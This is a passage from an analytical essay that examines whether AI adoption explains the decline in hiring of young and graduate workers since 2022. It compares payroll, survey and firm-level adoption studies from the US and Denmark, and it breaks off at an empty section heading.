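Exposed jobs "boomed" in 2020 only relative to other jobs, because hiring held up better in them and fewer people left. They lost this advantage as the rest of the economy recovered. The decline continued for more than three years, although it should have stopped in late 2022 if it were only a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as a reason to look for a lasting change that affects young workers, such as AI or remote work.

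The decline did not speed up, however, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its pace gives no sign that anything new began then. The difference shrank by 13 points in the roughly 29 months before the release, or about 0.45 points a month, and by another 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 0.4 points a month.

Employers might also have hired too many beginners during the pandemic and then needed fewer new ones for several years, which could have pushed beginners' employment below its old level even without AI. If so, the surplus staff would mostly be in their late twenties by 2026, and employment of 26- to 30-year-olds should have grown faster in jobs exposed to AI than in others. In the payroll records it grew slightly more slowly, although the difference isn't statistically significant.

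### The decline inside firms

The strongest evidence for a later start comes from a February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the estimates with firm-time effects, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. A start in 2024 would fit the spread of AI much better than one in 2022.

A decline that became statistically significant in 2024 may have begun earlier. The first version of the study estimated a fall of 11.7 log points by July 2025 (for changes this small, a log point is close to 1%). The reported significance level implies a standard error of about 5, so an estimate had to reach about 10 log points to be significant. If the decline had started in November 2022 and grown steadily to 11.7, it would have passed 10 only in early 2025. Standard errors may have been smaller in earlier months, but a gradual decline can still go undetected for a year or more.

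The August 2026 revision raises a bigger problem. The researchers added new data, but they also improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. The table shows how the estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds changed, in log points relative to the least exposed quintile. The p-value in parentheses is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

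| Version and sample | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, larger employers | −11.7 (0.02) | −10.5 (0.02) |
| August 2026, same selection rules | −5.3 (0.26) | −12.8 (0.02) |
| August 2026, nearly all suitable firms | −6.8 (0.03) | −11.3 (0.003) |

Under the original selection rules, the estimate for the most exposed quintile more than halved and lost significance, while the estimate for the next quintile hardly changed. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the firm-time estimates sensitive. One likely reason for the sensitivity is that many firms employ only a few young people in each quintile, so moving one or two to a different quintile can noticeably change the result.

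The new estimate is consistent with the old one, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 14 log points to a rise of about 4. But if AI is the cause, the most exposed jobs should decline most, and within firms they no longer appear to. The decline within firms is also less than half the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations overall. Although the samples differ, this suggests that much of the overall gap comes from differences between firms. The revision still supports some decline within firms, but the 2024 start date depends on the earlier estimates and is less certain than it seemed.

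### When employers could use AI

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, was the only widely used AI product released early enough that it could have affected the job market before ChatGPT. It became publicly available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues point out that Copilot can't explain why unemployment risk also rose among office staff and lawyers. Business versions of ChatGPT's technology came out in March and August 2023.

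The best evidence on firms' use of AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

| Period | What the survey asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
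| September 2024 | Producing goods or services | about 6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 18% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17–20% |

The figures for early 2024 and September 2025 come from Goldschlag (Economic Innovation Group). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports 68% growth over the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 6% a year earlier. The last two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

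Counting firms understates how many workers AI could affect, because large firms use it more. Weighted by employment, the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32%. Workers may also use AI at firms that aren't counted as users. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. A manager whose team works faster with a chatbot might leave a vacancy unfilled even if the company has no AI system of its own.

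Even so, AI use was probably too limited in 2022 and 2023 to explain a large fall in hiring. It became a more plausible cause in 2025, when more firms adopted AI and the models improved rapidly. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in a year.

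The employment gap has not widened faster since then, although any effect of these more capable models would take time to show up.

### Cutting back in anticipation

Anticipation of AI is unlikely to explain a drop in hiring that began in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few employers outside the technology industry had reason to expect AI to do entry-level work. It might explain a drop that began soon after the release.

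Surveys also give little sign that firms were preparing to use AI soon. At the start of 2025, only about 9% of firms planned to use it within six months, according to the Federal Reserve, and by the end of June actual use was in line with those plans. Employers who were already holding back on hiring because of AI must therefore have been looking more than six months ahead.

In an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers saw evidence of what AI can do and concluded that it could automate more white-collar work than they had thought, but they didn't change their hiring plans accordingly. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training. This is evidence against the idea that anticipation of AI greatly reduced hiring, although the plans firms state in a survey may differ from what they do when a vacancy arises.

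Frank and colleagues also argue that if anticipation of AI had caused the early rise in unemployment risk, the risk should have kept rising as AI spread. Instead, it levelled off. This objection is less persuasive for people starting their careers, because a firm that only stops recruiting them doesn't cause any unemployment claims.

### Why employment can fall after postings level off

The gap in postings stopped growing after 2023, but the gap in young people's employment was still growing in mid-2026. Both can be true because postings reflect current recruitment, while employment reflects recruitment over several years.

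If employers cut hiring once and keep it at the lower level, postings drop and then stay flat, while the number of young workers keeps shrinking until departures match the new hires.

A single cut in hiring could explain some or all of the growth in the payroll gap, depending on how quickly young workers leave their jobs or turn 26. If 40% did so each year, a cut in late 2022 large enough to produce the 15% gap of July 2025 would have widened the gap to about 17% by June 2026. The actual gap was 19%. If fewer did, as in the cohort example, a single cut could explain the whole increase. The widening since July 2025 is therefore only modest evidence of a new cause.

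Iscenko and Curto Millet use the same delay to explain why employment began to fall around the time of ChatGPT's release. When postings dropped in spring 2022, firms gradually stopped replacing the people who left, so the effect on employment became visible months later.

### What an early start rules out

Generative AI came too late to have started the decline. The gap in postings and the difficulties of the class of 2021 both began before the Fed raised interest rates, which is a similar but smaller problem for the view that higher rates started it. Tariffs came later still. Of the causes economists usually propose, only remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic came early enough to explain the first signs.

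AI could still have become a cause later. Suppose that in 2023 higher interest rates reduced postings for exposed jobs by 20% relative to other jobs, and AI had no effect. By 2025, the effect of rates had faded to 10%, but AI reduced postings by another 10%. The gap would be about 20% in both years, so an event study would show a flat line even though AI caused half the gap in 2025. The stable gap in postings after 2023 is therefore weaker evidence against AI than it first appears.

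This explanation requires one cause to have faded at about the same rate as the other grew. A single cause that lasted throughout, such as remote work, would be a simpler explanation. The dates alone can't settle the matter, particularly for the most recent period. The LinkedIn data end in December 2024 and the postings and claims data end in 2025, so they cover little or none of the time when AI agents were widely available. Only the payroll records continue into mid-2026.

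## Are graduates hit harder than other young workers?

AI can do much more of an analyst's work than of a cook's, and analysts are more likely to have degrees. If AI were the main reason employers hired fewer young people, hiring should have fallen more for graduates than for people of the same age without degrees, regardless of when the decline began.

EPI compared exposure using a score that combines six earlier measures and is zero for the average occupation. Among people aged 22 to 27, graduates' jobs averaged 1.00, and the jobs of people without a four-year degree averaged −0.61.

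Ozimek and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) noted that unemployment had risen more over two years among recent graduates than among young workers without degrees. They argue that this comparison, which seems to fit the AI explanation, is misleading.

### Counting people who have stopped searching

People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a group's unemployment rate can fall even if no more of its members find jobs. Ozimek and Goldschlag found that a disproportionate number of people aged 22 to 25 without degrees had given up looking over the previous year. Graduates of that age were about as likely to be working or looking for work as in mid-2023. *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?* compares this to a school whose average score on a standardized test rises because its weakest students skip it.

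These invented figures show how people giving up can reverse the comparison. Each row describes 100 young people.

| | Working | Searching | Neither | Unemployment rate | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, before | 84 | 4 | 12 | 4.5% | 84% |
| Graduates, after | 83 | 5 | 12 | 5.7% | 83% |
| Non-graduates, before | 70 | 6 | 24 | 7.9% | 70% |
| Non-graduates, after | 68 | 6 | 26 | 8.1% | 68% |

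The unemployment rate rises by more than one percentage point among graduates but by only 0.2 points among non-graduates, even though non-graduates lose twice as many jobs.

Ozimek and Goldschlag compared employment rates, the share of people in each group who have a job. The rate fell for 22- to 25-year-olds with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Excluding students made the non-graduates' results slightly worse, so rising college enrollment doesn't explain their decline.

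The employment rate can also mislead, because it falls when people stop working for reasons unrelated to hiring. Waldron found that fewer young non-graduates have been working or looking for work since 2006 because of illness, disability and other reasons, not discouragement about job prospects. Some who stopped searching may therefore not have wanted a job.

The share of young non-graduates working or looking for work has fallen by seven percentage points since 1997, according to Goldman Sachs research that Fortune (2025) reported. That decline, about a quarter of a point a year, is too slow to explain a sudden change.

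### Where hiring slowed

EPI also found similar trends in the two groups' employment rates. Its twelve-month averages for people aged 22 to 27 show that unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years.

Hiring also slowed in many jobs that AI can't do. Monthly hires fell from 4.1% of all employees in the year to March 2023 to 3.3% in the year to March 2026. EPI found that hiring fell less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in others. The largest fall was in leisure and hospitality, which employs about 15% of young non-graduates and 8% of young graduates.

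The information sector, which includes software publishing, has lost 8.5% of its jobs since 2023. But it employs only 2.3% of young graduates, and because it grew so fast before 2023, it is just 2% smaller than in 2019.

EPI also points out that 85% of young graduates work in broad occupation groups that have grown since 2023. This is weaker evidence against AI as a cause, because the growth figures cover workers of all ages. Employment of analysts, for example, could rise even if firms stopped hiring new graduates for those jobs.

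Unemployment rose about as much for graduates as for non-graduates, even though hiring fell less in the industries where graduates work. Something may therefore have hurt graduates in particular, although part of the rise in their unemployment came from more of them looking for work. EPI, however, concludes that it is hard to argue that new graduates are uniquely losing jobs to AI.

According to EIG, unemployment among 15- to 18-year-olds rose 4 percentage points from its lowest point after the pandemic, compared with 1.5 points among recent graduates. About three quarters of employed teenagers work in hotels and restaurants, shops, entertainment, or health and social care, and at most 8% are in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) also uses teenagers' seasonal jobs to show that hiring slowed in sectors AI hardly affects.

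However, the share of teenagers with a job had risen far above its pre-pandemic level and has since fallen back to it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, with or without degrees, the share barely recovered from the pandemic before falling again. So although the fall in teenage employment is good evidence of a general slowdown, it may have a different cause from graduates' difficulties.

### Whether AI could also hurt people without degrees

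Some young people without degrees do work that AI can take over. According to EPI, about 12% of young people without degrees work in office and administrative support. Ozimek and Goldschlag doubt there are enough of these jobs to matter much. Customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds from 2018 to 2021, and data entry workers made up 0.2%. If AI had eliminated a fifth of the jobs in both occupations, this age group would have lost about 0.6% of its jobs.

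AI could also hurt non-graduates indirectly. Suppose it eliminates ten junior office jobs, and the ten graduates who would have filled them take shop jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees. Graduates' employment stays the same and non-graduates' employment falls by ten. Comparing the two groups would then make AI look like an unlikely cause, even though it caused all ten losses.

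Graduates have probably taken some jobs that would have gone to non-graduates, since graduates of AI-exposed majors have moved into retail and food service. But this can't be the main reason non-graduates are struggling. If it were, restaurants would be hiring as many people as before, but hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality.

The similar losses of graduates and non-graduates are therefore strong evidence that AI isn't the main cause of young people's difficulties in general. They are weaker evidence that AI isn't the main cause for graduates, because the two groups could have suffered similar losses for different reasons.

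### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Most of these comparisons end before AI use became widespread. Fairlie and Wu argue that 2026 may be the first year in which enough employers used AI for researchers to detect an effect on new graduates. They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer in school.

The analysis covers only June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market. Young graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in these months than in the rest of the year, so comparing a summer with a spring would be misleading.

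The summer unemployment rate was 6.3% in 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The 2026 figure is within the range of the previous four summers.

Fairlie and Wu then used difference-in-differences and event studies to compare recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49 and with young people without degrees. These comparisons help to separate changes specific to recent graduates from changes that affected all graduates or all young people. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group.

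Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Even with them included, unemployment did not rise significantly in 2026.

Finally, they examined whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations more exposed to AI or better suited to remote work. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, though this is again only weak evidence about people looking for their first job.

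The study is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment in 2026, but it is less informative about a gradual effect of AI. If AI had already raised unemployment in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those summers would understate its effect. The 2026 rate was also a percentage point higher than in 2022, although 2022 was an unusually good year to look for work.

### What a small survey can detect

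A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there was no effect, or that the survey was too small to detect it. Suppose a survey reaches 2,000 recent graduates each summer, and 7.3% of them are unemployed. The standard error of that rate is:

√(0.073 × 0.927 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0058, or 0.58 percentage points

The difference between two such summers has a standard error of about 0.82 points, so it must reach about 1.6 points to be statistically significant. Comparing one summer with the average of the previous four lowers the threshold to about 1.3 points. Subtracting the change in another group's rate raises the threshold again, because that rate is uncertain too.

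An effect of AI could easily be smaller than this. In the payroll records, 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022 were in the two quintiles most exposed to AI. If AI eliminated 9% of those jobs, about 5% of all young workers would be affected. If four fifths of them found other work, unemployment would rise by about one percentage point, probably over several years. If none did, it would rise by about five points, which the survey should detect. Fairlie and Wu's results therefore count against mass unemployment among graduates, but not against a modest effect.

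Meng and Chen show that results from the same survey can depend heavily on the method. They used the survey's data up to September 2026 to repeat their comparison of young and older workers in AI-exposed jobs. Using national totals, they found a relative fall of about 12% for young workers. When they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the fall was only about 2% and not statistically significant.

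The second calculation gives a combination with a handful of respondents the same weight as one with many. It also leaves out any combination in which the survey found no workers in an age group, so it can miss cases where young people disappeared from an occupation altogether. The first calculation seems a better guide to the number of jobs lost, though it depends more on a few large occupations.

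### Graduate jobs in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues faced a related problem. Most of the occupations highly exposed to AI employ many graduates, so they controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree in 2017. The table shows how this changed the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25. Figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

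| Controls | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Graduate share | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Graduate share, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

In the researchers' preferred sample, which starts in 2018, controlling for the graduate share halves the gap. With all three controls, the gap is 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, controlling for the graduate share alone removes more than two thirds of the gap.

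The estimate of −8.0 is no longer statistically significant, but it is compatible with anything from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs, so it doesn't show that the gap is zero. It is imprecise because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a graduate share above 35%. Programmers, for example, can't be compared with similarly educated workers in jobs with very low AI exposure.

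The regression has to make the comparison in steps. It can compare programmers with secondary school teachers, who are in the middle exposure quintile. It can then compare shop assistants, who are also in the middle quintile, with warehouse labourers, who are in the lowest. Adding the two differences estimates how programmers compare with equally educated people in jobs that AI can hardly do. Each step adds uncertainty, and the result is reliable only if exposure has the same effect in jobs with many graduates as in jobs with few.

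The smaller estimate is better if education matters for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because the pandemic disrupted schooling. If AI has its effect partly through education, the larger estimate is better. The age pattern doesn't help to decide between them, because disrupted schooling would also hurt only young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at occupations with few and many graduates. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the least AI-exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. A similar gap appeared among workers up to age 30. A decline in the quality of graduates can't easily explain this gap in occupations where most workers don't have a degree, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

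In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. This counts against the AI explanation and suggests that something hurt graduate jobs in general. But almost all these occupations are at least moderately exposed, so the comparison covers a narrow range. The exposure scores may also be too crude to rank graduate jobs.

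Together, the two results suggest that AI or something closely related to it hurt young people in office jobs that don't require a degree, and that graduates faced an additional problem. They don't support treating the full 18-point gap as AI's effect on graduates.

### Payroll records and a national survey

The gap is also much smaller when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat their comparison with the American Community Survey, a national survey large enough to study young workers by occupation. The table shows the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles from 2022 to 2024.

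| Data | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Payroll records | −13.2 |
| National survey | −2.2 |
| National survey, full-time civilian employees | −1.9 |
| National survey, without weights | −4.7 |
| National survey, full-time civilian employees, without weights | −4.2 |

The margin of error for the survey's main estimate runs from −5.5 to +1.1, so chance in the survey alone can't explain the difference from the payroll records. The payroll records cover only full-time employees, but that can't explain the difference either, since restricting the survey to similar workers hardly changes the gap.

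Changes in the survey's weights explain a little of this. A weight is the number of people a respondent stands for, set so that the survey's totals match the population. The Census Bureau changed the weights in 2024 because it had improved its estimates of immigration. If each hospital cleaner in the survey stands for 100 people in 2022 and 110 in 2024, employment of cleaners seems to grow by 10% even if the survey finds the same number of them. The bureau advises researchers to compare percentages rather than totals.

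Without the survey weights, the gap widens from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is less than a quarter of the way from the weighted figure to the payroll estimate. Unweighted counts are also imperfect, because they depend on who answers the survey.

Much of the remaining difference may arise because the payroll sample lacks small and new firms. If young analysts join start-ups instead of banks, the payroll study shows a loss of jobs, while the national total stays the same.

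Both sources show a large gap in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people doing 25 points better in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Without the weights, this difference shrinks by 13 points.

According to EPI, about 30% of young graduates work in professional and business services, finance or information, compared with 13% of young non-graduates. Another 36% of young graduates work in private education and health services or the public sector. Office jobs for graduates could therefore have fallen sharply while graduates as a group did no worse than other young people.

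For the country as a whole, the survey is the better source up to 2024, and its results are consistent with a small gap at most. It doesn't cover 2025 or 2026, when the gap in the payroll records kept widening.

### More graduates and less demand for degrees

College graduates were losing their advantage over other young workers long before ChatGPT. According to Conversable Economist (2025), Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed found that the unemployment rates of high-school and college graduates aged 22 to 27 have been converging since about 2010, except during the pandemic. AllMind cites San Francisco Fed research showing that demand for college degrees in job postings has fallen steadily since 2010.

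Employ America also points out that graduates had lost their advantage over the rest of the labour force years before generative AI.

A growing supply of graduates would add to the problem. Suppose there are 100 graduates for 100 graduate jobs, and the number of graduates then grows by 2% a year while the number of jobs grows by 1%. After ten years there are about 122 graduates for 110 jobs, so roughly one graduate in ten doesn't have a graduate job. New graduates would suffer most, because people who already have these jobs tend to keep them.

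Tucker mentions rising education among workers in AI-exposed occupations as a possible reason some employment trends shifted around the start of the pandemic. For example, people may study longer and start work later, which would reduce the number of employees in their early twenties. But Ozimek and Goldschlag found that college enrolment in this age group was about the same as three years earlier, so longer study is unlikely to explain the more recent decline.

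Gradual, long-term changes in supply and demand fit the slow loss of graduates' advantage better than they fit the jump in unemployment in early 2025. They also don't easily explain the payroll gap, because a steady fall in demand for degrees should have opened that gap before late 2022, unless the last of the pandemic boom hid it.

Comparing graduates of different majors avoids some of these problems, because everyone in the comparison has a degree. Employ America found that unemployment had not necessarily worsened more since before the pandemic among graduates of majors more exposed to AI. But in the Census Bureau data that Orr, Tucker and Warren used, employment and earnings fell among graduates of the most exposed majors. Both findings can be true, because graduates who take worse-paid jobs or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

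## Do employers that use AI hire fewer beginners?

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not which employers use it. If AI is the reason employers hire fewer beginners, those that adopted it should have reduced such hiring more than similar employers that didn't. Economists have made that comparison with American and Danish data, and their findings range from no effect to a large fall in hiring.

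### American firms that advertised for AI staff

There is no public list of firms that use AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, inferred adoption from job postings. They searched 199 million postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 in which an employer wanted someone to build generative AI into its work. A firm with at least one such posting counts as an adopter. In the May 2026 version of the study, 10,433 of 281,111 firms (3.7%) are adopters, but they are large and employ 16% of the workers in the sample.

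The employment figures come from LinkedIn profiles and run to March 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger count people in the lowest two of seven seniority levels as junior. The company that supplies the data assigns these levels based on a person's current job, work history and age.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed almost the same path at AI adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter also gives a result of about 9%, and it removes the effect of any shock that hits both groups equally.

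Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter after 2022, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80% cut in junior hiring, dividing 4.0 by an average of 5.06 hires. But 5.06 seems to be the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Their descriptive figures imply that a typical adopter hires about 15 juniors a quarter, so the cut is probably closer to 27%.

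Experiments have found that AI tools help beginners most, which might seem to make beginners more attractive to employers. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how they could lose jobs anyway. Suppose a firm has ten juniors and its output stays the same. AI takes over a fifth of their work, so two jobs disappear. It also makes juniors 25% faster at the rest, so 6.4 people can do what eight did before. Finally, it lets juniors do some work that only seniors could do, which is enough for one more job:

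10 − 2 − 1.6 + 1 = 7.4

In job postings from 1,000 firms, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior postings at firms that adopted AI, although this estimate is only marginally significant. They found no such decline in those firms' senior postings, and no sign that juniors were taking over senior work.

### Whether adoption came before the fall

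Junior employment began to fall when only roughly 5% of the eventual adopters had advertised for AI staff, which makes the fall harder to attribute to their use of AI. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired less because they expected AI to do the work soon, and point out that mentions of AI on companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023.

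The adopters may also have hired fewer juniors because of something else they had in common. About 24% of them are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing firms within the same industry doesn't change the result, so this overhiring is less likely to be the whole explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that adopters had not shrunk more than other firms after unexpected interest-rate rises between 2015 and 2021, but none of those rises resembled the ones in 2022. Remote work is harder to rule out. If adopters had more staff working from home than other firms in their industry, they may have hired fewer juniors for that reason.

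A more convincing test uses the date when each firm first advertised for AI staff. In the eight quarters before that date, junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms. It began to fall about two quarters after the date and was 8% lower after eight quarters. Because the data end in early 2025, the eight-quarter figure can only come from the few firms that had advertised by early 2023.

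This test is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If firms lose juniors only after they advertise for someone to integrate AI, the average loss for all eventual adopters should have been well below 9% in mid-2024, because roughly a third of them had not yet advertised. Both results can be right if many firms started using AI long before they advertised, but then the date of the advertisement is a poor guide to when a firm adopted AI.

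### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Workers can also say whether their employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed people in 11 Danish occupations in which chatbots are useful, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of everyone's jobs, hours and pay.

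About 43% of the workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how these and the other workplaces changed after November 2022 and found no difference in total hours, hiring, departures or the share of workers who were early in their careers. That share was initially about 8%, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect on it of more than a third of a percentage point. A loss of a third of a point would be about 4% of early-career jobs, less than half the fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found for juniors.

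AI chatbots had no effect on early-career jobs even at workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own version and trained staff to use it. At these workplaces, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28% did so daily. Employers seem to have reorganized work instead of reducing it. Of the workers who saved time with a chatbot, 85% spent it on other tasks. Some workers also had new tasks, such as teachers who now spend time detecting homework that AI wrote.

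The comparison group also used AI, which is a weakness of the study. Where employers took no initiative, about 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. With encouragement alone, those shares rose to 76% and 18%. The study therefore compares heavier AI use with lighter use. If AI reduced hiring at both kinds of workplace, the difference between them would understate its effect.

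The employment records also end in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the more capable tools of 2025 and 2026 had a larger effect.

### Danish firms followed to late 2025

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), from Denmark's central bank, has more recent results. The researchers used an official survey of firms' technology, followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023, and compared them with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

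Because firms that adopt AI differ from other firms, Bonin and colleagues compared each firm's employment with its own trend, which they projected from 2021 and 2022. After two years, adopters had fallen 6% further below their trend than other firms had, and by late 2025 the difference was 11%. It came from reduced hiring, mainly in occupations exposed to AI. Adopters' employment was about 25% below trend in those occupations and 7% below in others. The fall was also sharper among young workers with a university education.

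All of the effect on total employment came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Larger firms that adopted AI shifted away from exposed occupations but kept their total employment on trend.

A firm can fall below its path without shrinking. Suppose its employment grew by 10% a year in 2021 and 2022, then by 6% a year until the end of 2025. It would be about 10% below trend:

1.06³ / 1.10³ ≈ 0.895

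If small firms that boomed after the pandemic were also quick to try AI, their return to normal growth would look like an effect of adopting it. Before 2023, adopters closely followed the paths the researchers fitted for them, but that is little reassurance because the researchers fitted the paths to those same years. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference, because a firm may plan its technology and staffing together.

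### Why the studies disagree

The later data explain only part of the disagreement between the Danish studies. For the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an effect on employment of more than 2%, but the central bank's estimate was already about 6%. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | What counts as adoption | Last data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for staff to integrate AI | March 2025 | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
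| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | December 2024 | No effect on early-career jobs |
| Bonin and colleagues | First reporting AI use in 2023 | Late 2025 | Total employment 11% below trend |

Encouraging workers to use a chatbot costs a firm almost nothing and doesn't necessarily change how many workers it needs. Recruiting a specialist to build AI into the firm's systems is a bigger commitment and would probably affect hiring more. But in the American study, a firm that doesn't advertise for AI staff counts as a non-adopter even if all its analysts use a chatbot. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this "silent" adoption and think it makes their estimate too small.

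Early adopters differ from other firms. In the American data, they average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI?* that Danish firms are more likely to adopt AI if they are large or have good digital infrastructure. Such differences are least likely to distort Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate, because firm characteristics explain only about 1% of the variation in whether employers of people in the same occupation encourage chatbot use.

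The studies also measure different outcomes. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used data from 41 countries to study foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, because a headquarters' decision to adopt AI is less likely to depend on hiring conditions at each affiliate. Juniors' share of the workforce fell at these affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. For example, if a firm with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires ten more seniors, the junior share drops from 40% to about 36% even though no junior jobs are lost. The result supports the view that AI favours experienced workers, but not the view that adopters have cut many beginners' jobs.

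### Effects on employers that don't use AI

Like other difference-in-differences estimates, these comparisons miss any cut in hiring that AI adopters and other firms both make, for example because both expect AI to do the work soon. They also overstate the national drop in hiring if other firms hire the people adopters turn away. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, thinks this has happened in Denmark, where total employment shows no clear effect of AI.

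Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects on other firms must be small, because if adopters haven't changed how many people they employ or what they pay, they can't have changed the competition for workers. This is reasonable for effects through the job market, but a firm can stop hiring after reading about AI even if none of its competitors use it. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible reason for the decline in early-career jobs.

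The results for adopters can still show how much of the decline comes from adoption itself. In the American data, adopters employ 16% of workers and a smaller share of juniors. A 9% fall at these firms would remove at most about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the sample:

0.16 × 0.09 ≈ 0.014

If AI were the only cause of the gap in the payroll records, it would have displaced at least 5% of young workers. The two figures are based on different definitions of a beginner, but the kind of AI adoption that Hosseini and Lichtinger measure seems too rare to explain most of that gap.

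The Danish figures are similar. The share of early-career workers in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points by the end of 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that decline, or nearly a quarter. Bonin and colleagues also attribute about a quarter of the weaker employment growth in AI-exposed industries to firms adopting AI. They attribute the rest to those industries having more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

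### Job-seekers in industries that adopted AI

Unemployed people should find work more slowly if employers in their field have adopted AI and need fewer staff. Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve Board economists, tested this with the Current Population Survey in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They gave each person an AI exposure score based on occupation and an AI adoption score based on how many job postings in the industry ask for AI skills.

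Since language models arrived, the rate at which unemployed people find work has fallen most for those with high scores on both. Workers with high scores on both were hardly more likely than others to lose a job. People employed in these fields changed employers less often but changed what they did within a job more often, which fits the Danish evidence that employers reorganize work.

Slower hiring alone can raise unemployment permanently. If a share $s$ of workers lose their job each month and a share $f$ of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at:

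$$u^* = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

With $s$ at 1% and $f$ at 24%, unemployment settles at 4.0%. If $f$ drops to 22.8%, it settles at 4.2%. Ahn and Carollo estimate a similar rise, about 0.2 percentage points, in the rate that US unemployment tends towards, but they stress that the estimate is very uncertain.

This supports the view that AI has weakened hiring more than it has caused layoffs. But the results cover workers of all ages, and people looking for their first job have no previous occupation to score. The adoption measure also describes whole industries and depends on demand for AI specialists. That demand was strongest in technology, where hiring would have slowed even without AI. Ahn and Carollo think uncertainty about the economy and about what AI can do may have contributed. They also see recent signs of recovery among the most affected workers.

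### What employers plan to do

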